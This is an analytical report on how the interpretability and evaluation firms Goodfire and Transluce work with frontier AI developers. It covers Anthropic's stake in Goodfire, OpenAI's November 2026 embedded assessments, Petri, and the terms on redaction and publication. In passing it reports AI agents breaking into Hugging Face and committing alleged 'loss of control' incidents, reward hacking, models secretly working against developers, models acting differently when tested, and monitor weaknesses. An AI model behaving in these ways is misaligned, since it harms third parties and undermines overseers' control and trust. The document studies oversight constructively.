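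When Goodfire announced its funding in April 2025, it promised "targeted initiatives with frontier model developers" but didn't name any developers. Anthropic invested in that round. When Huang asked how the two companies worked together, Ho talked about their shared belief in interpretability and mentioned no joint project. The first agreement with a frontier developer that Goodfire has disclosed is its November 2026 agreement with OpenAI.

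One company profile, by Contrary Research, claims otherwise. It states that Ember underpins internal evaluations at several frontier developers. I wouldn't put much weight on this claim, because the profile names none of the developers and gives no source. It also dates Goodfire's partnerships with Rakuten, Apollo and Haize Labs to before 2024, even though it says the company was founded in June 2024.

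Contrary Research also gives Ember's prices, which suggest a product for researchers and small teams. Goodfire charged $1.90 per million tokens on the larger Llama model and limited each organisation to 50,000 tokens a minute. An organisation using the full limit continuously for a year would have paid about $50,000. Goodfire could presumably have raised the limit for a big customer, but selling Ember at these rates would not have repaid $207 million of investment. The custom work it now offers a few "design partners" is a more plausible way to do so.

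Hobbhahn's second story fits this record fairly well. Goodfire began with catastrophic risk but found most of its named customers elsewhere. Hospitals and biology institutes can't give Goodfire any say over how OpenAI trains its models, but income from them makes it easier to refuse a bad contract with OpenAI or another frontier developer. Frontier safety would suffer if Goodfire's best researchers became too busy with genomics to work on it, and the customer list doesn't show how the company divides their time.

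Transluce, the nonprofit, has the stronger record of use by frontier developers. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use its transcript tool, Docent. One technical reason is that a developer can try a transcript tool on its own records without giving anyone the weights, and can stop using it without changing how it trains models. Docent is easy to sell because it is easy to adopt, but a developer also gives up little by dropping it.

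Goodfire has reached frontier developers more easily through published research than through sales. Cammarata's essay on neurons excited several people at OpenAI. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, quotes one of them, who posts as roon, recalling that Cammarata had told him of breakthroughs beforehand. Personal ties like these carry ideas into a company without any customer relationship, but they are hard to trace, and enthusiasm among OpenAI's staff doesn't show that the company changed how it trains its models.

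### Looking for a changed decision

The natural place to look for a supplier's effect on a release is the system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model. The most specific claim about either supplier is still Transluce's statement about Docent and Claude 4, which does not describe what Docent found. Goodfire does not claim in its funding announcements of April 2025 and February 2026 to have helped assess any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

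Transluce's appeal for $11 million lists users, discoveries and endorsements. It doesn't mention a postponed release or an added safeguard, either of which would have strongly supported its case. The endorsers it names include Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Ethan Perez of Anthropic. Perez also left a comment praising the work on investigator agents, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind commented that Docent had been influential. Nanda's comment is the closest anyone comes to crediting Transluce with a change, but he was talking about the practice of reading transcripts and named no decision at Google DeepMind.

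The tools may have had effects that system cards don't show. A system card describes the finished model and the tests the developer chose to report. If engineers use Docent to find and repair broken tasks halfway through training, the card may describe only the repaired test. It may report that a monitor caught certain attacks without naming the company that built the monitor. A developer also has little reason to disclose that it nearly released something dangerous before a contractor noticed the problem.

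How much silence should count depends on how often real influence would leave a public trace. Suppose that somebody thinks it equally likely that a supplier changed a decision and that it didn't. If s is the chance that a changed decision would go unmentioned, the probability of influence after finding no mention is

s / (s + 1)

If developers credited suppliers in eight out of ten such cases, s would be 0.2 and the probability would fall from 50% to 17%. If they credited them in one out of ten, s would be 0.9 and the probability would fall only to 47%. The second assumption seems closer to the truth for system cards.

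The suppliers' silence is more informative, because they gain from telling such stories and both publish a good deal about themselves. Still, confidentiality agreements could prevent them from naming a decision, and they may not know what a developer did with their findings. The absence of examples in their publicity is therefore moderate evidence that large, visible changes have been rare. It is very weak evidence about small changes, such as a corrected benchmark or a different threshold on a monitor.

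Transluce has a similar concern. When asked how it might fail, it described good tools that win users without fundamentally changing how people understand AI, or oversight methods that don't keep up with AI development.

For comparison, outsiders did visibly change a release decision in June 2026. Hashim relays reports that the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet because of concern about its use in cyberattacks. In a memo to staff, Sam Altman said the government would approve access customer by customer during the preview. It is clear what OpenAI would have done without this intervention, whereas the evidence on suppliers doesn't show what developers would have done without them. The officials were able to block the release even though they had no better view of the model's internals than Goodfire would have had.

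Suppliers may therefore influence developers more by helping people who have such power than by selling to the developers themselves. Transluce says that governments have used its systems to evaluate risks to public safety, and it is a contractor to the EU AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose models. A finding that reaches a regulator can have consequences that the developer doesn't control, but this approach is limited by the regulator's access to the model.

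### Petri, a tool that went the other way

Anthropic has meanwhile given its own tool Petri, which it released as open source in October 2025, to an outside organisation. Petri works much like Transluce's investigator agents. An "auditor" model simulates a range of situations and talks to the model under test, and a "judge" model then scores the transcripts for deception, sycophancy, cooperation with harmful requests and similar faults. Anthropic says that it has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and that the UK's AI Security Institute made Petri a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research.

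Anthropic later handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that also maintains the testing tools Inspect and Scout. The third version, released with the handover, separates the auditor from the model under test so that users can adjust each one. It also connects to Bloom, another Anthropic tool, which examines a chosen behaviour in more depth. An add-on called Dish runs tests with the instructions and surrounding software that a model would have in real use, because a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

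Petri's history supports the argument that a developer can build tools instead of buying them. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme developed Petri, and Anthropic began using it regularly on its own models, even though it already had access to Docent. Petri has also spread much as Transluce hoped its own tools would, from open release to use by a government institute. But because Petri began at Anthropic, it reflected Anthropic's assumptions about what to test and how to score it before anyone else could revise them.

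Anthropic's reason for giving Petri away is more encouraging for suppliers. It wanted the tool to be independent of any AI company, so that others would regard the results as neutral and credible. An in-house team can copy a supplier's methods and hire its researchers, but it can't provide neutrality. If developers come to need results that regulators, customers and rivals will believe, an independent supplier can sell them that neutrality, which keeps its value after the method is published.

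How much independence Meridian gains depends on what happens when it disagrees with Anthropic. If Meridian added a test on which Claude did badly, Anthropic could keep using the old version of Petri for its own assessments, since Petri is open source. But outsiders could run the new version on the released Claude and publish the result, and Anthropic would then have to explain why it had left the test out.

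## OpenAI's agreements with Goodfire and Transluce of November 2026

Anthropic gave Petri away so that outsiders would trust its results. By autumn 2026, OpenAI needed that kind of trust more urgently. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and California sued the company around the time it announced its agreements with outside assessors. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

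In September, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee, and on 12 September Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI also agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement between AI companies and the Trump administration. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research had run a similar pilot inside OpenAI over the summer and found weaknesses in its internal monitoring, which OpenAI says it has since fixed, though the two groups had not verified the fixes.

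On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's assessors. METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. Apollo is to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.

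Zvi Mowshowitz points out on thezvi that OpenAI linked the programme to the accord without mentioning Altman's pledge. The accord is much easier to keep, because OpenAI can meet it by arranging even narrow assessments, whereas the pledge was about how much the assessors would be able to see.

### What Goodfire and Transluce will do

Goodfire will place interpretability researchers inside OpenAI, where they will use Goodfire's platform to monitor training runs, debug unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. Mother Jones quotes Goodfire as describing "deep access to OpenAI's internal models and systems", and calls these details the vaguest of the four.

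Monitoring a training run probably means working on checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves during training. Suppose a probe for reward hacking averages 0.1 at one checkpoint and 0.4 at the next. Goodfire could direct OpenAI's engineers to the training between those checkpoints, where they could look for a task that rewards cheating. Without the probe, they might have to wait for a behavioural test to reveal the problem. Goodfire's researchers will have to fit new probes and autoencoders to OpenAI's models, and perhaps refit them as training continues.

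OpenAI's description leaves open whether Goodfire will also help train models on interpretability signals. "Improve alignment" could include using a probe's score as part of the reward. Goodfire's Tom McGrath has said he would not endorse this for frontier runs without a strong solution to evasion. If OpenAI uses probes this way, Apollo may find out, because OpenAI is giving it records of interventions in training.

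Transluce will examine OpenAI's tests rather than repair its models. It will assess how well OpenAI's post-training alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Post-training is the stage after a model has learned from a large body of text, when the developer trains it to follow instructions and behave well.

One way to do this is to compare the evaluations with what models did elsewhere. Suppose Transluce searches the records of past training runs and finds six kinds of deception, but OpenAI's evaluations test for only four of them. A model could then pass every test and still deceive people in the other two ways. Transluce will be able to make this sort of comparison because OpenAI is giving it many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. It can also use some of its own tools and evaluations on the models in the pilot.

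Transluce will also see raw chains of thought. For the few models in the pilot, at least, these could help it explain findings like o3's false claims, whose causes it couldn't test from outside.

The pilot lasts only six weeks and starts in early December, so it includes Christmas and New Year. A person reading one transcript every ten minutes, eight hours a day, would get through about 1,400 in 30 working days, so Transluce will have to leave most of the reading to language models. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site and also relied heavily on AI agents for their analysis, though they wrote that these had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, said the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. Transluce has more time and has built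 tools for this kind of work, but people will still have to check its judge models.

| | Goodfire | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Monitor training runs, debug unwanted behaviour, improve alignment | Review the scope and quality of OpenAI's alignment evaluations |
| Duration | Not reported | Six weeks from early December 2026, with a follow-on of about eight weeks intended for early 2027 |
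| Access | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; raw chains of thought; selected evaluations; past transcripts; safety case documents |
| Audience | Mainly OpenAI's own researchers | OpenAI and the public |
| Publication | Findings as the work progresses; rules for review not reported | Its own report, which OpenAI may ask to redact; no results on internal-only models |
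| Payment | Not reported | None; OpenAI covers computing costs, devices and workspace |

The safety case documents on Transluce's list set out OpenAI's argument, with evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use. From them, Transluce should be able to see how much OpenAI relies on each evaluation. A flaw that Transluce finds in a test matters more if OpenAI's argument depends heavily on that test.

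Transluce's payment arrangement differs a little from what OpenAI offered a year earlier. In November 2025, OpenAI said that it offered compensation to all its outside assessors, that some declined it, and that no payment ever depended on the results. It counted both direct payment and subsidised use of its models as compensation. By that definition, Transluce is being compensated, although it can hardly use the computing time for anything other than testing OpenAI's models. The prospect of a follow-on assessment probably gives Transluce a stronger reason to be lenient. Transluce wants that work, the details are not final, and OpenAI could still decide against it after reading a harsh report.

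Goodfire sells this kind of work, so payment would be normal. Without seeing the terms, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI is paying a fee or giving Goodfire something else of value, such as the chance to develop its platform on frontier models.

### Who decides what the public learns

Under OpenAI's terms of November 2025, outside testers signed non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviewed and approved their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The contract excerpts OpenAI released call the tester "Supplier" and allow research uses of the work only if they are non-commercial and OpenAI has approved them in writing. Confidential information included the outputs of unreleased models, anything the tester produced using those models, and the terms of the contract.

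OpenAI had earlier told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it reported outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". The testers therefore could not publish on their own or count on OpenAI to publish their findings, though OpenAI did approve several critical or detailed reports, including METR's on GPT-5 and Apollo's on o1.

Similar terms applied as late as June 2026. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it the final model, a "railfree" version and raw chains of thought, all through the API. METR (2026) notes at the start of its report that OpenAI's communications and legal team required review and approval of the post. Lawyers have an obvious reason to check for trade secrets, but it is less clear why an independent evaluation should need approval from communications staff, whose job is to protect the company's reputation.

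Transluce has better terms. It keeps editorial control of its report, though OpenAI can read the report in advance and request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Under the older terms, OpenAI could hold up a whole report by withholding approval. Now the report should appear with some parts missing, and Transluce can state publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It will also list the access it requested and what OpenAI approved or declined. METR and Redwood had less freedom in the summer pilot because they couldn't independently disclose OpenAI's redactions.

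However, "other non-public information" covers nearly everything Transluce will see, including the evaluations under review. OpenAI could use its right to redact sparingly, or remove so much evidence that readers have to take the conclusions on trust. If Transluce disagrees with a redaction, it can go to its contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that isn't enough, it can also approach the committee directly. The committee will receive the unredacted findings regardless of what OpenAI allows Transluce to publish.

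The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is stricter, because no redaction or explanation can lift it. Under the 2025 contract excerpts, a tester could wait until OpenAI released a model and then ask for approval to publish. Transluce doesn't say whether the new ban also ends when a model is released. Even if it does, it would last indefinitely for a model that OpenAI never releases, including one that behaved too badly to release, which the public would have good reason to ask about.

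Apollo's terms are more detailed about what happens when OpenAI and the assessor disagree. Six people from Apollo will work within OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on evaluations, internal deployment and detectability. OpenAI may request the redaction of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Transluce's statement contains no such limit. Apollo can also explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

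The attestation rule covers what Apollo hears from staff. If an engineer tells an assessor that OpenAI switched off a monitor for a week during internal use, Apollo can't publish this on the engineer's word alone. It can look for independent evidence, such as the monitoring records, or ask OpenAI to formally attest that the statement is true. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that some information was missing, but perhaps not what it was.

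This protects OpenAI from the publication of rumours, and an assessor should want to confirm such a claim anyway. But it also lets OpenAI keep a true statement out of a report if no record of it exists or Apollo can't get the record. OpenAI may refuse Apollo information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, so it can sometimes withhold both the attestation and the evidence that would have made the attestation unnecessary.

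The rules on these points are unknown for Goodfire. OpenAI says Goodfire will publish "learnings and findings", which could mean anything from a frank account of failures in a training run to a technical paper about a new probe. If OpenAI can review Goodfire's drafts under the 2025 terms, Goodfire has much less freedom to speak than Transluce.

### The criticisms and OpenAI's replies

Most critics welcomed the programme but objected to its limits. Mowshowitz praised the choice of assessors and was glad that OpenAI had let them in without, in his view, being forced to. He also thought the access was nothing like an employee's. Transluce agrees, and wrote in its announcement that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

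The assessors' scopes are narrow. METR proposed a broad survey of misalignment, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that it had agreed to something narrower. METR may also assess OpenAI's monitors, if the two organisations agree on the scope. Mowshowitz noted that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an evaluator's main function.

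OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said the company expected to deepen the relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurance, said it was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, those most important for assessing key safety claims. This argument has some merit, since a six-week review with a clear question may find more than a year of unfocused work inside a large company. But OpenAI also decides which safety claims are key, and it would be natural for a company to choose the ones it expects to do well on.

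Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, criticised the limits on talking to staff. She said only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all, and that such conversations "help you find your blind spots". Apollo's assessors may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

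OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can get statements from the company about things they learn informally. This helps an assessor who already knows whom to ask, but it does little for an employee who has noticed a problem and doesn't want the company to know who reported it, since the assessor would have to tell OpenAI that the employee had approached them before hearing the details.

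Von Arx also objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees message one another. The NPR report includes no reply from OpenAI to this objection. Slack would be most useful for learning how people at OpenAI make decisions. Assessors might learn, for example, that a team had doubts about an evaluation months before anyone wrote them into a safety case. Slack also contains personal conversations and commercial plans unrelated to safety, so a company could reasonably refuse to give assessors full access. OpenAI could still search it for an agreed list of terms and let the assessors read the results.

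AI companies also worry that evaluators could take what they learn to rivals. This applies to Transluce more than most, because it hopes to place staff inside several developers. OpenAI's protocols for the programme include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, and OpenAI can also screen Transluce's staff for conflicts of interest, security and confidentiality before they start. These checks are sensible, but a company with the power to approve each person could also use it to keep out a critic, and an outsider would find it hard to tell why someone had been rejected.

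The sharpest criticism came from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed. All three had been closely involved with METR's report on Hugging Face. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI ostensibly dismissed them for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. They argue that the programme's structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to, and see the programme as a retreat from Altman's pledge.

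Tomek Korbak, one of the three, had been OpenAI's technical contact for outside evaluators in the Hugging Face investigation. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to "quietly walk back". He thought embedded auditing works only if auditors get the same access as an employee, rather than being hired for a specific job. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, recalled that in the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements to their access. He asked colleagues why these talks were happening at all when Altman had already made a public commitment. The NPR report includes no reply from OpenAI to Korbak.

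The three have a grievance against their former employer, which may bias their criticism. But they also know more than most critics about how OpenAI deals with outside evaluators, and the published terms support their central point. Whether the pledge has been permanently weakened depends on what OpenAI does next. It calls this a first phase, and the follow-on with Transluce is supposed to bring broader access.

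The dismissals may affect the assessments regardless of why they happened. Employees deciding how much to tell Transluce now know that three colleagues who worked with outsiders lost their jobs over sharing information. Some will answer only what they are asked, and Transluce has no way to measure what they leave out.

Mother Jones went further and argued that an investigation isn't truly independent if OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and can set different terms for each of them. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI for copyright violations, which OpenAI denies.) Different terms can make sense for different work, but an assessor negotiating alone can't easily use another's better terms as a precedent. Transluce plans to report its conditions against the AEF-1 standard, which will make them easier to compare with those in later agreements.

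In September, Anthropic pledged to take on embedded evaluators with employee-level access, which would suit Transluce's plans. If Anthropic keeps the pledge, Transluce could ask OpenAI to match the terms. The pledge offers less to Goodfire, because it covers evaluators and Goodfire's work at OpenAI is mostly finding and repairing faults. Goodfire would also be an awkward choice to judge Anthropic's models, because Anthropic owns shares in it.

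### How much influence the agreements could bring

Goodfire's agreement brings it closer to training decisions than any of its earlier work did. Its tools will be available inside OpenAI, where its researchers will use them, and the people who receive its findings can act on them quickly. If a Goodfire probe shows that a batch of tasks is teaching a model to cheat, an engineer could remove those tasks the next day without anyone having to persuade a board or a regulator.

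That change would count as influence if OpenAI's own interpretability team would otherwise have missed the fault or found it too late. Outsiders would learn of it only if OpenAI admitted the fault or Goodfire was free to describe it. The agreement therefore gives Goodfire strong access and a good chance of changing a decision, but it provides little public evidence. A published account that named the fault, the date Goodfire reported it and what OpenAI did next would be much more convincing than another general statement that the tools improved alignment.

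Goodfire also has little recourse if OpenAI ignores its findings. It can complain privately, but mainly to the same organisation that decided not to act. Transluce has access to the Safety and Security Committee, but nothing in the public descriptions gives Goodfire the same access. Goodfire can also apply commercial pressure by leaving the agreement, and it has already turned down an approach from OpenAI to buy it.

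Transluce's work would have to go through more steps to change a decision at OpenAI. Transluce would have to find a fault in an evaluation and persuade OpenAI to repair it. A model would then have to fail the repaired test, and OpenAI would have to change its training or release plans as a result. During the pilot, Transluce may have only the safety case documents to tell which evaluations OpenAI takes seriously when it decides on a release, so it could spend a week improving a test whose result nobody consults.

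The follow-on assessment would help with this because it is to include information on how evaluation results inform release decisions. Transluce could then concentrate on the tests that matter to those decisions and ask what OpenAI would have done if a result had been different. An outsider needs to answer a similar question to tell whether a test influenced a decision or was merely used. The eight weeks intended for 2027 would be more useful for this purpose than the six weeks already agreed, but OpenAI is not yet bound to provide them.

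Transluce is better placed than Goodfire to publish its findings, within the limits on redaction and unreleased models. Its report could put pressure on OpenAI even if the company ignored the findings at first. If Transluce reported that OpenAI's evaluations miss a common form of deception in a released model, other researchers could look for it through the API, and journalists could ask OpenAI why its tests hadn't found it. Transluce could report the same fault in an internal-only model only to OpenAI and the committee.

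OpenAI has previously published its responses to an outside safety review. In 2025, before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, it fine-tuned a version to behave as dangerously as possible, to estimate the worst that a malicious user could do with it. It invited outside assessors to review the method over several weeks, and changed the final fine-tuning process in response to their recommendations. OpenAI's paper and system card list the recommendations it adopted and give its reasons for rejecting the others. The review changed a safety test, not the release decision itself. Transluce's statement includes no similar commitment from OpenAI to respond publicly to Transluce's findings.

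## Who owns and funds the suppliers: Anthropic's stake in Goodfire and OpenAI's approach

Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, owns shares in Goodfire, whose researchers work inside OpenAI. Anthropic invested in April 2025, in the second of Goodfire's three funding rounds.

| Round | Announced | Amount | Lead investor | Reported valuation | Anthropic's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | August 2024 | $7 million | Lightspeed Venture Partners | None found | Indirect, through a fund it runs with Menlo Ventures |
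| Series A | April 2025 | $50 million | Menlo Ventures | $200 million or $250 million | $1 million |
| Series B | February 2026 | $150 million | B Capital | $1.25 billion | Not named |

Goodfire's three lead investors are venture capital firms. Lightspeed and Menlo took part in all three of its funding rounds. B Capital joined in the Series A, according to Goodfire, and led the next round ten months later.

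Secondary sources give two figures for the Series A valuation. *Goodfire*, a profile by Mehta (2025) published by Contrary Research, puts it at $200 million, and AIM Research's *If AI Writes All the Code Then Why Did Anthropic Invest* puts it at $250 million. Both could be right, because investors quote a company's value either before the new money arrives (pre-money) or afterwards (post-money), and a company worth $200 million before receiving $50 million is worth $250 million afterwards. Neither source specifies which kind of valuation it means, but $250 million post-money is the best guess because it is consistent with both figures.

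### What Anthropic bought

Anthropic contributed $1 million of Goodfire's $50 million round. On the day of the announcement, The Information reported that this was Anthropic's first investment in another startup, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic-Backed Goodfire Raises $50 Million to Access AI’s ‘Internal Thoughts’*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the investment by saying that people's understanding of AI systems must keep pace with the systems' abilities. He called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for turning opaque networks into ones that people can understand and steer. He didn't mention buying Goodfire's tools or getting early access to its research.

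A month earlier, Anthropic had raised $3.5 billion and said it would spend part of it on its own interpretability research. Its investment in Goodfire was about 0.03% of the $3.5 billion. Goodfire probably gained more from having Anthropic's name and Amodei's statement in its announcement than from the investment itself.

Neither company has announced the size of the stake, but Anthropic must have bought less than 2% of Goodfire. Its $1 million was 2% of the $50 million Series A, and the founders, employees and earlier investors kept a large part of the company. The stake Anthropic bought equals $1 million divided by the post-money valuation, which would be 0.4% if the valuation was $250 million.

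The Series B then reduced the percentage, because Goodfire issued new shares to the new investors. If the $1.25 billion valuation includes the $150 million raised, the round sold 12% of the company. An investor who bought nothing in that round kept 88% of its earlier percentage:

stake after Series B = (1/V) × (1 − 150/1,250)

| Assumption about the Series A | Anthropic's stake after Series A | After Series B |
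|---|---|---|
| No valuation, only the size of the round | Under 2% | Under 1.76% |
| $200 million, including the new money | 0.50% | 0.44% |
| $250 million, including the new money | 0.40% | 0.35% |
| $250 million, before the new money | 0.33% | 0.29% |

The calculation would change very little if the $1.25 billion were a pre-money figure, since Goodfire would then have sold 10.7% instead of 12%. Any shares Goodfire has since issued to employees would lower all the percentages slightly. The table also excludes any indirect interest Anthropic has through the seed round, and its figures are correct only if Anthropic neither sold its shares nor bought more in the Series B.

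That last assumption is the least certain. Goodfire ended its list of Series B investors with "and others", so Anthropic could be among them. SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026), whose headline gives the wrong amount, reprints the press release, which lists existing and new investors separately and names Anthropic in neither group. Work-Bench, which invested in both earlier rounds, isn't named either. An investor can skip a round and keep its existing shares, and The Information still described Goodfire as Anthropic-backed in November 2026.

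Even if Anthropic took part in the Series B, it is unlikely to have become a large shareholder. Each $1 million invested in the round bought 0.08% of Goodfire, so Anthropic would have needed to invest about $600,000 to keep a 0.4% stake and about $58 million to reach 5%. The larger sum would have been more than a third of the round, and Goodfire would have had strong reason to mention an investor of that size.

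At 0.35% of Goodfire, Anthropic's stake was worth about $4.4 million in February 2026. That is too little to matter to Anthropic's finances, and ordinary voting rights on a stake that small would almost never decide a shareholder vote. Anthropic could still influence Goodfire through a special right in its investment agreement or through investors the two companies share.

### Menlo Ventures, which invests in both companies

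Anthropic's more important link to Goodfire is through Menlo Ventures. According to Menlo's *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025), the firm first backed Goodfire in the seed round through the Anthology Fund, which it leads jointly with Anthropic. AIM Research describes this as a $100 million fund for startups that build on Anthropic's Claude models or work on basic problems in AI. Anthropic was therefore connected to Goodfire from the seed round, eight months before it invested under its own name.

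The two sources disagree about how Anthropic made the later investment. AIM Research says the $1 million came through the Anthology Fund, while Menlo calls it Anthropic's "first direct investment into another company". Menlo was a party to the deal, so its account is more likely to be right. The difference affects who votes the shares, which would normally be Anthropic if it invested directly and usually the fund's manager if the fund holds them.

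Menlo also took a seat on Goodfire's board when it led the Series A. Deedy Das, the partner who announced the investment, said it was his first. A director can do much more than a shareholder with 0.35%, because boards normally approve budgets and any sale of the company, and directors can ask about major customers. Menlo hasn't published the size of its stake. At a post-money valuation of $250 million, the Series A investors together bought 20%, and Menlo, as lead investor, probably took a large share of that.

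Menlo has also invested heavily in Anthropic. Newcomer's *Anthropic’s Pending IPO Has Silicon Valley on the Edge of Its Seat* describes how Menlo, Lightspeed and others had to raise new funds and ask their own backers to invest alongside them to provide the huge sums Anthropic wanted. Menlo and Lightspeed, which led Goodfire's first two rounds, therefore both have a large interest in Anthropic's success.

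The link may weaken in time. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, is the first formal step towards selling its shares to the public. Once the shares trade publicly, Menlo could sell its holding, usually after a waiting period of some months. If it did, it would have less reason to care whether Goodfire's work helped one of Anthropic's rivals. Such filings must also name anyone who owns more than 5% of the company, so readers can check whether Menlo does.

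Menlo's board seat is the only formal right that either firm has announced. Menlo's post and Goodfire's Series A and Series B announcements don't specify whether Anthropic's shares carry votes, whether it receives regular reports from Goodfire, or whether it has any say over a sale. Venture investors commonly receive financial statements if they hold more than an agreed number of shares, and a $1 million investor may fall below that threshold. These statements might show how much money comes from a large customer, but they wouldn't normally describe what Goodfire had found in that customer's models.

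A right to hear about purchase offers would be more valuable. Some companies give an investor advance notice of a proposed sale, or the chance to match the price. If Anthropic had such a right, it could have learned in the summer of 2026 that OpenAI was trying to get better interpretability tools and how much OpenAI was willing to pay. Anthropic is not publicly known to have this right, but only the investment agreement could show whether it does.

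### OpenAI's approach

OpenAI considered a much closer relationship with Goodfire than the one it announced in November. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI leaders, including Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times over the summer. At the time, OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. According to the Chinese technology site ITHome, which summarised the report, a senior OpenAI executive proposed either buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion or making another commercial deal. Goodfire's managers thought that staying independent and selling to several developers might be worth more in the long run, and the companies did not agree on a sale.

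A single news organisation reported this account, citing unnamed people. It is unclear how firm the proposal was, since exploring a purchase can mean anything from mentioning a figure in conversation to making a written offer. It is also unclear whether OpenAI would have paid in cash or in its own shares. Payment in shares would have made Anthropic a very small shareholder in OpenAI.

The price was more than four times Goodfire's February valuation. The Series B investors, who had paid $150 million for 12% of the company, would have received about $600 million within a year. Anthropic's 0.35% would have been worth about $17.6 million.

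Goodfire's managers must have expected a great deal from independence to give that up. Suppose they thought that Goodfire would be worth $20 billion if it succeeded and would stay at $1.25 billion if it failed. If p is the chance of success, refusing $5 billion made financial sense only if

20p + 1.25(1 − p) > 5

which requires p to be above 20%. They may have used quite different numbers, but any reasonable version of the sum requires a fair chance of growing far beyond $5 billion.

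Selling to several frontier developers was apparently a large part of that plan, though in February Tom McGrath had called those developers "terrible customers". The security breaches may have changed the market since then. A developer under investigation needs tools quickly and benefits from a supplier that others regard as independent. Goodfire would lose that advantage if one developer owned it.

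Commercial reasons for staying independent can also change. If Goodfire signs few other developers or runs short of money, the same managers could reasonably decide to sell in 2027. Goodfire's status as a public benefit corporation gives its directors more room to refuse a high offer, but doesn't oblige them to. They could argue that Goodfire would do more for safety inside OpenAI.

Menlo would have been in an awkward position if the proposal had reached the board, as a serious one normally would. If Menlo owned 10% of Goodfire and $20 billion of Anthropic shares (both figures are invented), a sale of Goodfire at $5 billion would have earned it $375 million more than a sale at the February valuation. But if Goodfire's tools then helped OpenAI take customers from Anthropic, a fall of only 2% in Anthropic's shares would have cost Menlo $400 million. A director in that position could honestly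 believe that Goodfire should stay independent, but outsiders could not have known which holding had shaped that belief.

There is no evidence that Menlo opposed a sale or told Anthropic about one. Directors generally owe the company confidentiality and loyalty, and a venture firm that leaked one startup's secrets to another would soon struggle to invest in startups. The conflict remains even without a leak, because the same director can help decide which developers Goodfire approaches, whether it grants any of them exclusive rights, and how much it charges.

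### A customer that might become the owner

Goodfire's work at OpenAI can also serve as a long trial before another offer. OpenAI will see how well the tools work on its own models and which researchers are most useful. Goodfire therefore has a financial reason to impress OpenAI, and what impresses OpenAI depends on the kind of finding.

If a probe reveals that some training tasks are teaching a model to cheat, Goodfire gains by reporting it, because the discovery shows that its tools are worth paying for. But if its probes work badly on OpenAI's largest models, an honest report could lower Goodfire's sale price. Goodfire therefore has more reason to overstate how reliable its tools are than to hide faults in OpenAI's models. It might readily tell OpenAI about an embarrassing fault in private but hesitate to publish it, because OpenAI might buy the company a few months later.

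OpenAI also has alternatives to buying Goodfire. Mehta warns that large technology companies often hire staff away from AI startups, sometimes through unusual deals that stop short of an acquisition. For example, a developer can pay to license the technology and hire the founders and leading researchers, which leaves the investors with a much weaker company. A buyer prepared to pay $5 billion for Goodfire could instead offer ten of its researchers $50 million each, for a tenth of the price. A developer that had already worked with those researchers for months could more easily choose which ones to recruit.

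This gives OpenAI some bargaining power, but Goodfire has some too. Goodfire has already declined to sell at a price that would have made its early investors a great deal of money, so OpenAI can't assume it will accept poor terms just to keep a sale possible. Goodfire's recent funding and its customers in other fields also make it easier for the company to give a potential buyer bad news.

### The secrets of competing developers

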